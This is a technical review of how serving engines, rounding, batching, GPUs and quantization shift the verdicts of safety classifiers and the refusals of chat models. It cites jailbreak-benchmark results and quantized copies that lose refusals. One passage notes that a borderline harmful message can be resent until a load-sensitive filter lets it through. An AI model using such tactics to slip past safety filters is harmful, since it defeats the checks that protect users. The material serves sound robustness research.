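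Transformers has also changed how it prepares images. Its older image processors use PIL and its faster ones use torchvision. A warning quoted in the forum thread *What means “using a slow image processor?* said the faster ones would become the default in version 4.52, even for models saved with the older ones, and that this would cause "minor differences in outputs". The thread was about Gemma 3, the model family Google used to build its image safety classifier, ShieldGemma 2.

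Hugging Face's *Image Processor*, for version 5.10.1, confirms that the library now uses torchvision if it is installed and PIL otherwise. Hugging Face keeps the PIL version of some older models for users who need exact numerical agreement with the original. Someone who installs torchvision for an unrelated purpose can therefore change how images are prepared for a classifier, much as installing a package changed the kernel in Blagojevich and Sunderland's decision models. The number of verdicts that would flip is unknown, because accuracy on everyday objects is a poor guide to performance on borderline images in a safety test.

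### Five engines and one reference

Moving a model from Transformers to a serving engine changes many defaults at once. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured the combined effect on five open chat models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They ran the models on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, and used Transformers as the reference. The four benchmarks covered school mathematics (GSM8K), science (GPQA), factual questions (SimpleQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

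They kept the weights, the 16-bit number format and the chip the same. They applied each model's chat template themselves, so that no engine could substitute its own, and sent one prompt at a time. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so random sampling could not explain the differences.

The largest gap was 16.6 points. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 78.47% on GSM8K under Transformers and 61.87% under Ollama. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, however, the best and worst results were less than 6 points apart, and for one 30-billion-parameter model on GSM8K the gap was only 0.09 points.

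Individual answers changed more than the scores did. Under Ollama, 27.37% of the DeepSeek model's GSM8K answers (more than 360 of 1,319) differed from the reference, while accuracy fell by 16.6 percentage points. The other 10.8 points were gains and losses that cancelled out, and changes from one wrong answer to another.

Pape and colleagues also tested two of the models on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests used to test whether attacks can get past a chat model's refusals. Llama 3.1 8B resisted consistently. The DeepSeek model's attack success rate varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines and was about 52% under vLLM. This is the experiment's only direct evidence on safety. It suggests that a model that already complies about half the time has many replies near the boundary between refusing and complying, but because it concerns a chat model's own behaviour, it gives no estimate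 for a guard model.

The experiment compared different engines, each at a fixed version. It shows what could happen if an update changed one engine's defaults to another's, but not how much a typical update changes.

### Start tokens, repetition penalties and what remains

To find the causes, Pape and colleagues switched off one feature at a time and reran three of the models on GSM8K and GPQA. Two defaults had the largest effects, and users can correct both.

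Ollama put a start token before the prompt even when the researchers chose the option to send text unaltered. The chat templates of Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek model already include this token, so the prompt began with two. LMDeploy also duplicated the token for the DeepSeek model, and removing the extra one raised the model's GSM8K score from 73.54% to 78.24%, almost the reference figure. Qwen3 4B, whose template does not use a start token, was unaffected.

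Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1. Such a penalty usually lowers the raw score of any token that has already appeared, dividing it by 1.1 if it is positive and multiplying it by 1.1 if it is negative. Suppose a model is working through a sum and the correct next token is "48", which has already appeared. The model gives it a raw score of 20, against 19 for "46", which has not appeared. The penalty lowers the score for "48" to 18.2, so the model writes "46" and continues with the wrong number.

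Correcting each default separately gave these accuracies on GSM8K:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama with its defaults | 74.30% | 61.87% |
| Ollama without the extra start token | 82.64% | 69.22% |
| Ollama without the repetition penalty | 75.97% | 73.54% |
| Transformers | 84.23% | 78.47% |

The start token lowered the Llama model's score by 8.34 points, and the penalty lowered the DeepSeek model's by 11.67. For the DeepSeek model, the two effects sum to 19 points, more than its whole gap of 16.6, so they are not additive. Both effects were smaller on GPQA, where removing the start token raised the Llama model's score by 4.55 points and removing the penalty raised neither model's score by more than about 2.

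Even with the prompts and settings aligned, the engines differ numerically because they carry out the same calculation in different ways. One source is prefix caching, in which an engine saves its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it for later prompts that start the same way. On GPQA, switching this off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 3.54 points under Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 under llama.cpp. Another source is tie-breaking between tokens with exactly the same score, where Transformers takes the token with the lower ID and LMDeploy's kernel picks arbitrarily. Making LMDeploy follow the Transformers rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points.

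Those 3.54 points are a net change of seven questions on a 198-question benchmark. Most of the other numerical changes were smaller, and none consistently helped or harmed the models. Some left the score unchanged even though individual answers changed. An operator can fix a start token or a penalty with one setting, but can avoid these differences only by giving up the features that make the engine fast.

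Pape and colleagues did not repeat this analysis on JailbreakBench, so their results do not show how much of the 8.9-point spread would disappear if every engine used the same start token and penalty.

### One-word verdicts and long reasoning

For a guard model that writes one word, adding an extra start token by default is probably more serious than applying a repetition penalty by default, because the extra token changes the input from which the network computes that word. A repetition penalty that counts only words the model has written cannot affect the first one.

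Some engines also apply the repetition penalty to words in the prompt, and Llama Guard's prompt contains both "safe" and "unsafe". If the penalty applies to both words, it cannot reverse their order, because it lowers both raw scores by the same rule, but it can still move a score across a threshold. Suppose both raw scores are positive and the one for "unsafe" is 2.2 higher. If the penalty reduces this gap to 2.0, the probability of "unsafe" falls from 0.90 to 0.88, assuming those are the only two options. An operator who blocks at 0.89 would then let the message through. If the engine checks only part of the prompt and that part contains just one of the two words, the penalty can reverse their order.

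Numerical differences should matter less for a one-word verdict than for a long answer. In the experiment, most engines' log-probabilities for the chosen token typically differed from the reference by less than 0.01 until the answers diverged. A change of 0.01 would move a guard model's score from 0.500 to 0.505, so it could flip only verdicts very close to the threshold. The experiment did not test whether guard models shift by that much.

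A judge that reasons at length has many more chances to go wrong, because an early change affects everything it writes afterwards. The reasoning models in the experiment diverged from the reference earlier than the others. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model's answers under Ollama were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter than under Transformers. A judge also has to repeat words from the policy and the reply it is assessing, which a repetition penalty discourages.

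A change in the judge's serving engine could alter a chat model's measured attack success rate. Researchers can check for this by having the judge relabel saved replies in the new environment and comparing the number of labels that change with the number that change between two runs in the old one.

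## Rounding, batching and hardware

A classifier's score can change even when its tokens, weights and settings stay the same, because the rounded result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. That order can differ between chip models, and it can vary with load on a single chip.

### The order of addition

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010.

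The binary formats that language models use have the same problem. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in the 16-bit format bfloat16. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, while adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1. In the 32-bit format, both orders give the same result. More digits shrink these differences but don't remove them. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, using Python's ordinary 64-bit numbers, and gets 102 different totals, all very close to the correct answer of zero.

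### How batches and chips change the order

A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, has many cores that work at the same time. If a batch contains many requests, each core can compute whole sums. With only a few requests, most cores would be idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum between several cores and adds their partial results. This can change the rounding. For example, if one core computes 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4 from left to right, again with three digits, it gets 1000. If two cores share the work, one computes 1000 + 4, which rounds to 1000, the other computes 4 + 4 = 8, and the total rounds to 1010. A classifier can therefore give the same message slightly different scores depending on whether it arrives alone or with fifty others.

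Engines also choose kernels based on the batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) describes an attention routine that splits its sums into more or fewer pieces depending on the batch. When a model runs on several GPUs, the amount of data in the batch determines how their results are combined.

Prefix caching can also change the order of additions. Suppose a kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32, and the engine has cached its work on the first 80 tokens of a 128-token prompt. If the kernel handles the 80 cached tokens and the 48 new ones separately, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second. Without the cache, it needs four blocks in total instead of five, so it groups the additions differently. This may happen often with guard models, because their prompts tend to begin with the same list of forbidden categories.

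According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), changing the GPU model changes the arithmetic in two ways. NVIDIA's software selects different kernels for different GPUs. The GPUs' tensor cores, which multiply matrices, also round internally in ways that NVIDIA does not document and that differ between generations. The number of GPUs matters too, because each GPU computes part of a sum, so using more GPUs divides the sum into more parts. Compilers can also alter the calculation, as a fault at Anthropic did in 2025.

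Even restarting a server can change the order. Some software tries several versions of a kernel when it starts and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran such a search for nine matrix sizes on three GPU models, and it chose the same version on all three GPUs for only three of the sizes. When they repeated the search on a single GPU, it chose a different version for one size, because the candidates were almost equally fast. This could account for some of the differences that Blagojevich and Sunderland found between restarted vLLM servers, though nobody has traced those differences to a cause.

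### Changing load

Some GPU kernels add results from different cores in the unpredictable order in which the cores finish, but the kernels that run a language model normally don't. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues that this order is mostly not why language models' outputs vary, although it is a popular explanation. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave the same bits every time.

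On this account, the same batch gives the same result, but batches vary because the engine groups whatever requests arrive together, and no user controls what other people send. If a kernel's rounding depends on batch size, outputs change with load. A kernel is batch-invariant if an input's result does not depend on which or how many other inputs share its batch. Most fast kernels lack this property.

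To test this explanation, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open chat model. Under greedy decoding, which uses no random sampling, the model produced 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 replies. At the next token, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

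This is strong evidence about the model and server tested, but weaker evidence about commercial services, whose operators may also spread requests over different hardware. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that judges on hosted services changed their verdicts between runs even with a fixed model version and no random sampling. It lists changing batches, hardware differences and token routing inside some large models as possible causes, but could not separate their effects from outside the services.

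To measure the effect of load, Xin and colleagues gave two chat models the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K benchmark under SGLang, first eight at a time, then 64, then all at once. The wording of the smaller model's replies changed on 790 problems and its final answer changed on 33 (2.5%), while its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. The larger model's answer changed on 16 problems.

An operator who tests a few messages of similar length and sees identical scores when the batch changes has learned little about longer or shorter messages, because the effect of batching can depend on length. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that changing the batch disturbed about 55% of one model's steps at one text length and none at another, because the kernels for some sizes happen to be batch-invariant.

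### Twelve set-ups for the same model

Yuan and colleagues ran four chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in twelve set-ups. These combined two types of NVIDIA GPU (the A100 and the L40S), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. All twelve used vLLM and greedy decoding.

The largest effect was on DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, the reasoning model that also varied most between serving engines. In bfloat16, the standard deviation across the twelve set-ups was 9.15 percentage points for accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. With that standard deviation, the best and worst accuracies must differ by at least 17 points.

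The 9-point figure is also an extreme case. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. The accuracy of the two models that do not reason at length varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24, and the length of their answers varied by about 100 to 200 tokens. In the 32-bit format, the variation on AIME'24 disappeared for all four models, and on the larger benchmarks it fell to 0.4 points or less.

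Yuan and colleagues found that answers diverged where the most likely next words had close probabilities. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% under another. The model therefore wrote a different word, and the rest of the answer followed from it.

Some apparent hardware effects have another cause. The chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that when a series of runs continued past midnight, up to 37.6% of the outputs differed between GPUs for this reason alone. They set a fixed date before taking their measurements.

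### Classifiers that run once

Scoring classifiers and guard models that answer with one word run their network once per message, so rounding can flip a verdict only when its margin is smaller than the numerical error.

Suppose a guard model's raw score z is its preference for "unsafe" over "safe", and the operator blocks everything above zero. Suppose a change of GPU then moves each z by 0.06, up or down with equal chance. This is close to the median shift of 0.063 that Cooper and colleagues measured between the top two tokens in bfloat16, though in chat models answering mathematics and science questions. If a test set of 10,000 messages has 200 per unit of z near the threshold, 24 messages lie within 0.06 of it. Half of them move towards the threshold and cross it, so 12 verdicts flip, or 0.12%. The other 9,976 messages are too far from the threshold to flip.

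Churn depends as much on how many messages are borderline as on the size of the rounding error. A test set with ten times as many borderline messages would have ten times the churn, 1.2%, from the same numerical error. In the 32-bit format, Cooper and colleagues measured a typical shift of about 0.00002 between the A100 and the L40S. In a test set with the same share of borderline messages as the original 10,000, that shift would flip about one verdict in 2.5 million.

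Raising the threshold does not avoid the problem. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran each prompt 50 times in changing batches and found that token probabilities moved noticeably between about 0.1 and 0.9 but hardly at all near 0 or 1. This happens because a small change in z changes the probability p by roughly p(1 - p) times as much. A shift of 0.06 in z therefore moves a score of 0.5 by 0.015, but a score of 0.99 by only 0.0006. With a blocking threshold of 0.99, scores near the threshold move very little, but their margins shrink by the same factor, so a decision still flips whenever z crosses the value corresponding to the threshold.

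Fu and colleagues also found similar variation on three NVIDIA GPUs and one from Huawei, and in models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. A small classifier is therefore not necessarily more stable than a large one.

The most direct evidence on single-pass classifiers comes from Kasa and colleagues, who trained 180 small models for sentiment, topic and emotion. In 32-bit precision, changing only the batch size flipped none of 226,104 predictions and moved probabilities by less than 0.00001. In bfloat16, it flipped some labels and moved one probability by 56.7 percentage points, so the numerical error can be larger than in the example above. Classifiers that compute the probability of the whole text under each possible label were the most affected, because their error grows with the length of the text. Llama Guard does not work this way, since it needs the probability of only one token.

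Activation probes gave similar results on film reviews and spam messages. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changing the batch size in bfloat16 flipped 0.14% of the verdicts of probes that read only the prompt. The same change altered the language model's own next token in 2.1% of cases, fifteen times as often. The model chooses from about 100,000 tokens, and the top two are often nearly tied, whereas a probe's two classes are usually well separated.

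Batching can also change the input, in which case a wide margin gives no protection. Many systems pad every text to the length of the longest one in its batch. If the padding goes on the left, a ten-token message occupies positions 2 to 11 in a batch padded to 12 tokens, and positions 40 to 49 in a batch padded to 50. GPT-2 has a separate learned value for every position, so a long message from someone else in the same batch changes what the network receives. In Kasa and colleagues' experiments, changing the padded length altered about one in five predictions of the GPT-2 classifiers. It altered none for BERT classifiers, which pad on the right, or for a Qwen3 model, which uses only the distances between tokens. Guard models built on recent language models mostly resemble Qwen3 in this respect.

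The content of other messages in a batch can also affect a message's score. Some 8-bit software sets its rounding scale from the largest values in the batch, so one unusual message makes the rounding coarser for all the others. Kasa and colleagues found that this changed up to 3.7% of labels in the most susceptible type of classifier they tested, with 256 messages in a batch. Choosing the scale in advance removed the effect.

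### Judges and other models that write at length

A judge that explains its reasoning before it gives a verdict makes hundreds of choices between tokens, and a flip at any one of them can redirect the rest. Cooper and colleagues use a simple formula for the chance that two runs part ways:

1 - (1 - p)^L

Here p is the chance of a flip at any one token and L is the number of tokens. If p is 0.1%, at least one token flips in 0.1% of one-token verdicts, 9.5% of 100-token answers and 63% of 1,000-token answers. In the configurations where outputs differed, the formula's predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rate.

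Cooper and colleagues ran three chat models with the same software on an A100, an L40S and an H100. Depending on the model and benchmark, 31% to 100% of the replies differed between at least two of the GPUs. Most differences in wording do not change the verdict. In the GSM8K results, for example, 790 changed texts led to 33 changed answers.

Judges on hosted services, however, change their verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that switching off random sampling cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them. The judges made general comparisons of answers and did not assign safety labels. The paper infers that batching and rounding caused the remaining flips, but does not test this.

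Even when a classifier stays the same, its verdicts can also change because the replies it reads have changed. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* tested probes on text as a model generated it. At the twentieth token, verdicts flipped between runs in 0.15% of cases where the text was the same and 12.9% where it had diverged. This is another reason to test classifiers and judges on saved replies.

### Batching and refusals

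Kadadekar's May 2026 workshop paper, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, examined whether batching changes chat models' refusals. The first of its four studies used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. It included 31,410 scored rows, each comparing one prompt under different serving conditions. The safety prompts contained harmful requests, attempts to get round refusals, and questions that test for social bias. The capability prompts tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

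Safety labels flipped in 0.51% of rows and capability labels in 0.14%. An automatic scorer had assigned the labels, and when a reviewer read 63 of the changed rows, only 17 showed real changes in behaviour. In most of the others, the scorer had mislabelled a reworded refusal. Correcting for this lowers the overall rate to about 0.16%. It also weakens the evidence that batching affects safety more than capability, because errors on reworded refusals add false flips mainly to the safety rows.

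Kadadekar then extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records, and the difference disappeared. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The safety flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the method of safety training did not explain which models flipped more. How often batching changed a model's wording at all was a better predictor of its safety flips (correlation 0.91). More flips went from complying to refusing (159) than from refusing to complying (81). An automatic scorer again assigned the labels, this time without manual correction, so the rates may be too high.

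The third study kept the batch size at eight and varied the other requests in the batch. It found no overall effect on safety, but could not have detected a change smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Of 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 went towards unsafe replies, the opposite of the pattern across the 15 models. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had shared a batch, and does not treat the result as grounds for separating users' requests.

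For the last study, Kadadekar took 55 rows whose scores had changed in the first one and ran them again on an H100 GPU:

| | Labels that flipped | Replies with any change in text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 22 of 55 | 25 of 55 |
| vLLM with batch-invariant kernels | 0 of 55 | 0 of 55 |

This is good evidence that kernels whose rounding depends on the batch caused these flips. The 55 rows were selected because they had already changed once, so 22 out of 55 can't be used to estimate how common flips are. The other 33 did not flip again, as expected if their first flips depended on borderline scores under particular conditions.

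The evidence is also narrow. The models were small, a single reviewer made the manual correction, and the kernel test covered one version of vLLM on one type of GPU. All four studies measured chat models' replies, and none included a guard model or a scoring classifier. Kadadekar concludes that operators should test refusals at the batch settings they use, but should look at quantization first because its effects were much larger in related experiments.

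### Batch-invariant kernels and their price

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each input in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. For matrix multiplication, the developer can compile one version and use it for every batch size. Attention over a long text is harder, because using one core for each sum would be slow. Thinking Machines Lab splits the text into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. A text of 1,000 tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, which the kernel combines in the same order each time.

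vLLM offers this as a mode that the operator has to switch on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature for NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onwards, several of AMD's Instinct chips and some Intel chips. An earlier version of vLLM's page listed only NVIDIA's newer H and B series, so support has widened. The developers have checked the mode on a list of models that includes members of the Llama 3, Qwen3, Granite and gpt-oss families. Guard models exist for these families, but the list does not name any of them. When a model runs on several GPUs, the mode does not yet work for certain unusual layer sizes.

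The cost is speed, and estimates of it vary widely:

| Test | Time compared with ordinary kernels |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, chat model, improved version | 1.6 times (42 seconds against 26) |
| Xin and colleagues, vLLM's mode | 2.8 to 10.3 times per output token |
| Xin and colleagues, SGLang's equivalent | 1.6 to 6.3 times per output token |
| Xin and colleagues, their own system, Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times per output token |
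| Kasa and colleagues, text classifiers in large batches | 1.3 to 1.5 times |

The largest slowdowns occurred when requests piled up on overloaded servers. Detent is faster because it keeps the engine's quick kernels and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen. Someone has to tune those values for the expected traffic, and runs with settings tuned for a different kind of traffic took up to 4.2 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels throughout training and use and calls their overhead minimal, so the large slowdown from today's general-purpose modes may not last.

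Figures per output token are a poor guide for a guard model that reads a long prompt and writes one word. Kasa and colleagues tested classifiers, which are a closer match because they also run once per text, and found almost no overhead for single texts.

On a shared server, one request that needs a deterministic result can slow down all the others. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that ten ordinary requests ran at a combined 845 tokens per second. When an eleventh request needed a deterministic result, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415. LLM-42 avoids this by generating all text with the fast kernels. For requests that need a deterministic result, it then checks the text using a fixed order of additions and goes back wherever a token differs.

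Classifiers allow a simpler version of the same idea, because only scores near the threshold are at risk of flipping. An operator can score every message quickly, then rescore the borderline ones under fixed conditions. In Kasa and colleagues' test, recomputing 22% of the inputs caught all 44 flips. An operator with fewer borderline messages would need to recompute less.

Another approach is to make the model less sensitive to numerical error instead of removing the error. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* trains a model to leave a wider gap between its top two tokens, aiming for twice the measured numerical noise. This adds no computation when the model runs, but it changes the weights, so the operator has a new classifier to test.

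### Identical results on different GPUs

Batch invariance makes results repeatable within one deployment, but it does not guarantee the same results on A100 and H100 GPUs, because each may add numbers in a different order. The simplest way to bring the results closer is to calculate in 32 bits. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, this cut the share of replies that differed between GPUs from at least 31% to at most 0.51%.

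The remaining differences show that LayerCast makes flips rare but does not eliminate them. The GPUs still add numbers in different orders, but the results are usually close enough to give the same token. Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse to remove the differences at their source. It uses ordinary arithmetic units, which follow a published rounding standard, instead of tensor cores. It also splits each sum the same way every time and combines the pieces in a fixed order, so the result does not depend on the GPU or on a speed test at start-up.

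With ReproFuse, the layers that do most of the multiplication gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100 in all seven test cases. With LayerCast, the results did not match across all three GPUs in any of them. Complete replies with ReproFuse matched in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, one reply differed because of an exact tie at a single token on the H100, but the final answer was the same. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace.

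ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, one GPU at a time, and GPUs from one manufacturer. They all used the same software versions, so they did not test whether scores would stay the same after a library update.

### Repeatable errors

A deterministic engine makes a guard model's verdicts repeatable, but not necessarily correct. If the model labels a threat as safe, it will label that threat as safe every time. In Xin and colleagues' GSM8K test, Detent used one setting for light load and another for heavy load. Each gave repeatable results, but the smaller model's accuracy was 93.5% with one and 94.2% with the other, so some answers that were consistently wrong under one setting were consistently right under the other.

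Determinism can also hide how close a decision was. If a judge's verdict changes when the question is repeated, the operator can at least tell that the case is doubtful. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends running a judge at least five times and reporting the share of items on which its verdict ever changes. In a deterministic environment, all five runs would agree, and the operator would have to look at the scores to find the borderline cases.

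If a filter's verdicts vary with server load, someone can resend a borderline harmful message until it gets through. Resending is useless when verdicts don't vary, but a message that gets through once will then always get through.

Batch-invariant kernels mainly help an operator trace changes. If an unchanged environment always gives the same scores, any difference after an update comes from the update, even a single flipped verdict. Switching to these kernels is itself an update that can change scores, because they round differently from the kernels they replace. An operator who chose a threshold with the old kernels should run the saved messages again before relying on that threshold.

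## Quantized copies of classifiers and models

Quantization rounds a model's weights, whereas chips round only intermediate results. A quantized copy is therefore, strictly speaking, a different model, but it usually keeps the original's name, and people tend to assume that the original's safety results still apply.

### Rounding to 8 and 4 bits

An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides the weights into small groups, often of 64. It spaces the available values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each group, then moves every weight to the nearest one. In a group whose weights run from -0.30 to 0.45, the values are 0.05 apart at 4 bits and about 0.003 apart at 8 bits. Three weights from this group would change as follows:

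| Original | 8-bit copy | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.1206 | 0.10 |
| 0.13 | 0.1294 | 0.15 |
| -0.07 | -0.0706 | -0.05 |

No weight can move by more than half a step, which is 0.025 at 4 bits and about 0.0015 at 8 bits.

The effect on a score depends on the input. If a message makes the network add the first two weights, the errors cancel and both the original and the 4-bit copy produce 0.25. If a message makes it subtract the second weight from the first, the original produces -0.01 and the copy produces -0.05. Different errors of the same size could have changed the first result but not the second.

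A 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the space of a 16-bit original, so a chat model can run on a laptop or phone. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that a third party often makes these copies with a single command, and that people usually check only whether the copy is still capable.

Copies with the same number of bits per weight can contain quite different errors. Round-to-nearest uses only the weights. Two other common methods, AWQ and GPTQ, also run sample text through the model and choose values that keep its results on that text close to the original's. GPTQ might turn 0.12 into 0.15, for example, to make up for an error elsewhere. In Kaya's builds, all three methods used 4.5 bits per weight (4 for the weight itself, plus its share of the numbers that describe each group). Kaya measured a cosine of only about 0.3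 between GPTQ's errors and those of round-to-nearest, where 1 means the patterns are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

### Three chat models before and after quantization

Kaya tested whether quantized copies of three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, still refused the same requests as their 16-bit originals. Each copy received the same prompts as its original. Kaya specified the main tests before collecting their data, but the record is in a private repository, not a public registry.

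In the "free start" setting, the model received 400 prompts that use jailbreak tactics, meaning attempts to talk a model out of refusing, and wrote the whole reply itself. In the "forced start" setting, it received 562 harmful requests, and Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply for it to continue. This second setting tests how easily someone can bypass a refusal. A judge model labelled whether each reply complied with the prompt.

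The 8-bit copies barely differed from the original models, but some of the judge's labels still changed. In the forced start, only 7% to 35% of the copies' replies matched the original's word for word, and the label changed for 9.6% of prompts with Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% with Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% with Qwen3-4B. Running the original twice had given identical text, so these changes came from the quantization. They went in both directions and did not make the models more or less safe overall, as the rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points, which chance could explain.

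The 4-bit copies roughly doubled the churn, and two of them also showed a net shift. In the free start, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts before quantization and 34.8% after, a fall of 10.3 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). The label changed from complying to not complying on 54 prompts and the other way on 13.

The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% against 9.5%, while its refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. It seems to have become more sensitive to the jailbreak style rather than better at recognising harm, so the change may not be an improvement in safety. The result for harmless requests is weaker evidence than the main one, because Kaya did not plan that comparison in advance or correct it for the number of tests.

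Qwen2.5-3B moved in the opposite direction, but only in the forced start, where its rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to the judge. Its rate on the jailbreak prompts did not change significantly. A safety test that used only one of the two settings would therefore have missed one of the two shifts.

Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting, but an earlier test nearly led to a false alarm. On the 200 jailbreak prompts in that test, the model's 4-bit copy complied 10 points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

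### Random errors of the same size

Any change to a model's weights might disturb its refusals. To test whether the specific rounding errors mattered, Kaya built copies of the two affected models with artificial errors of the same size. Kaya shuffled the real errors within each small group of weights in three copies, and replaced them with random noise in three others.

On average, compliance hardly changed in the copies with artificial errors. It shifted by -1.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with -10.3 for the real 4-bit copy, and by +0.4 for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with +6.2. This suggests that Llama-3.2-3B does not simply become more cautious whenever its weights are disturbed. Individual copies still varied considerably. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell by 7.3 points with one set of artificial errors and rose by 6.5 with another.

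Kaya then scaled the real rounding errors. One copy had half the error in every weight, one had twice the error, and a "mirror" copy had the same errors with their signs reversed, so a weight that rounding had raised by 0.02 went down by 0.02 instead.

| Share of the real rounding error | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| -1 (mirror) | -3.0 points | +3.7 points |
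| ½ | +2.7 | -5.8 |
| 1 (the real 4-bit copy) | +6.2 | -10.3 |
| 2 | +10.7 | -17.8 |

The change in harmful or compliant replies was almost proportional to the error and reversed direction with the mirror, although neither mirror result was significant on its own. This is good evidence that the two shifts came from the specific pattern of rounding, not just its size.

The evidence is less clear for Llama-3.2-3B than for Qwen2.5-3B. All three shuffled copies of Llama became less compliant, by an average of 4.8 points, and Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift may be a general response to disturbance. Six artificial copies per model are also too few to estimate how often a random error would produce a large shift.

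Among other 4-bit methods, AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift but not Llama-3.2-3B's. Q4_K_M, a popular format from llama.cpp, shifted neither model significantly, though it changed 15.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's labels and 11.5% of Llama-3.2-3B's. Q4_K_M uses 5 bits per weight, but the extra bits do not explain the lack of a significant shift, because a round-to-nearest copy of Qwen2.5-3B with the same 5 bits shifted by 4.1 points.

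### Quality scores as a safety check

People who make quantized copies often check them with a general measure of quality, such as likelihood, the probability that the model gives to some reference text. Such a check can miss changes in compliance. Kaya's half-size errors lowered the probability of each token in a set of harmless replies by only about 0.5% on average, probably too little to show up in the check, but Llama-3.2-3B's compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points.

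A larger loss of likelihood did not mean a larger shift in safety either. Of the three models, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least likelihood at 4 bits but had the largest free-start shift. A different 4-bit format, MXFP4, reduced Qwen2.5-3B's likelihood nearly twice as much as the default format did, but left its forced-start behaviour almost unchanged. Kaya ran no benchmark of ordinary tasks, so the study does not show whether one would have predicted safety shifts better than likelihood did.

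Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that kind of check on 45 quantized builds of six chat models with up to about 7 billion parameters, using scores for the wording, meaning and coherence of their answers. In nine builds, quality fell by no more than 2 points or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 builds made with AWQ or GPTQ.

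The most extreme case was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose main quality score rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate fell by 68 points. An engineer who tested safety only if quality had dropped would have approved this copy without testing its safety. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a broader comparison of compression methods that included quantization, also found that how well a model kept its performance did not indicate whether it had stayed safe.

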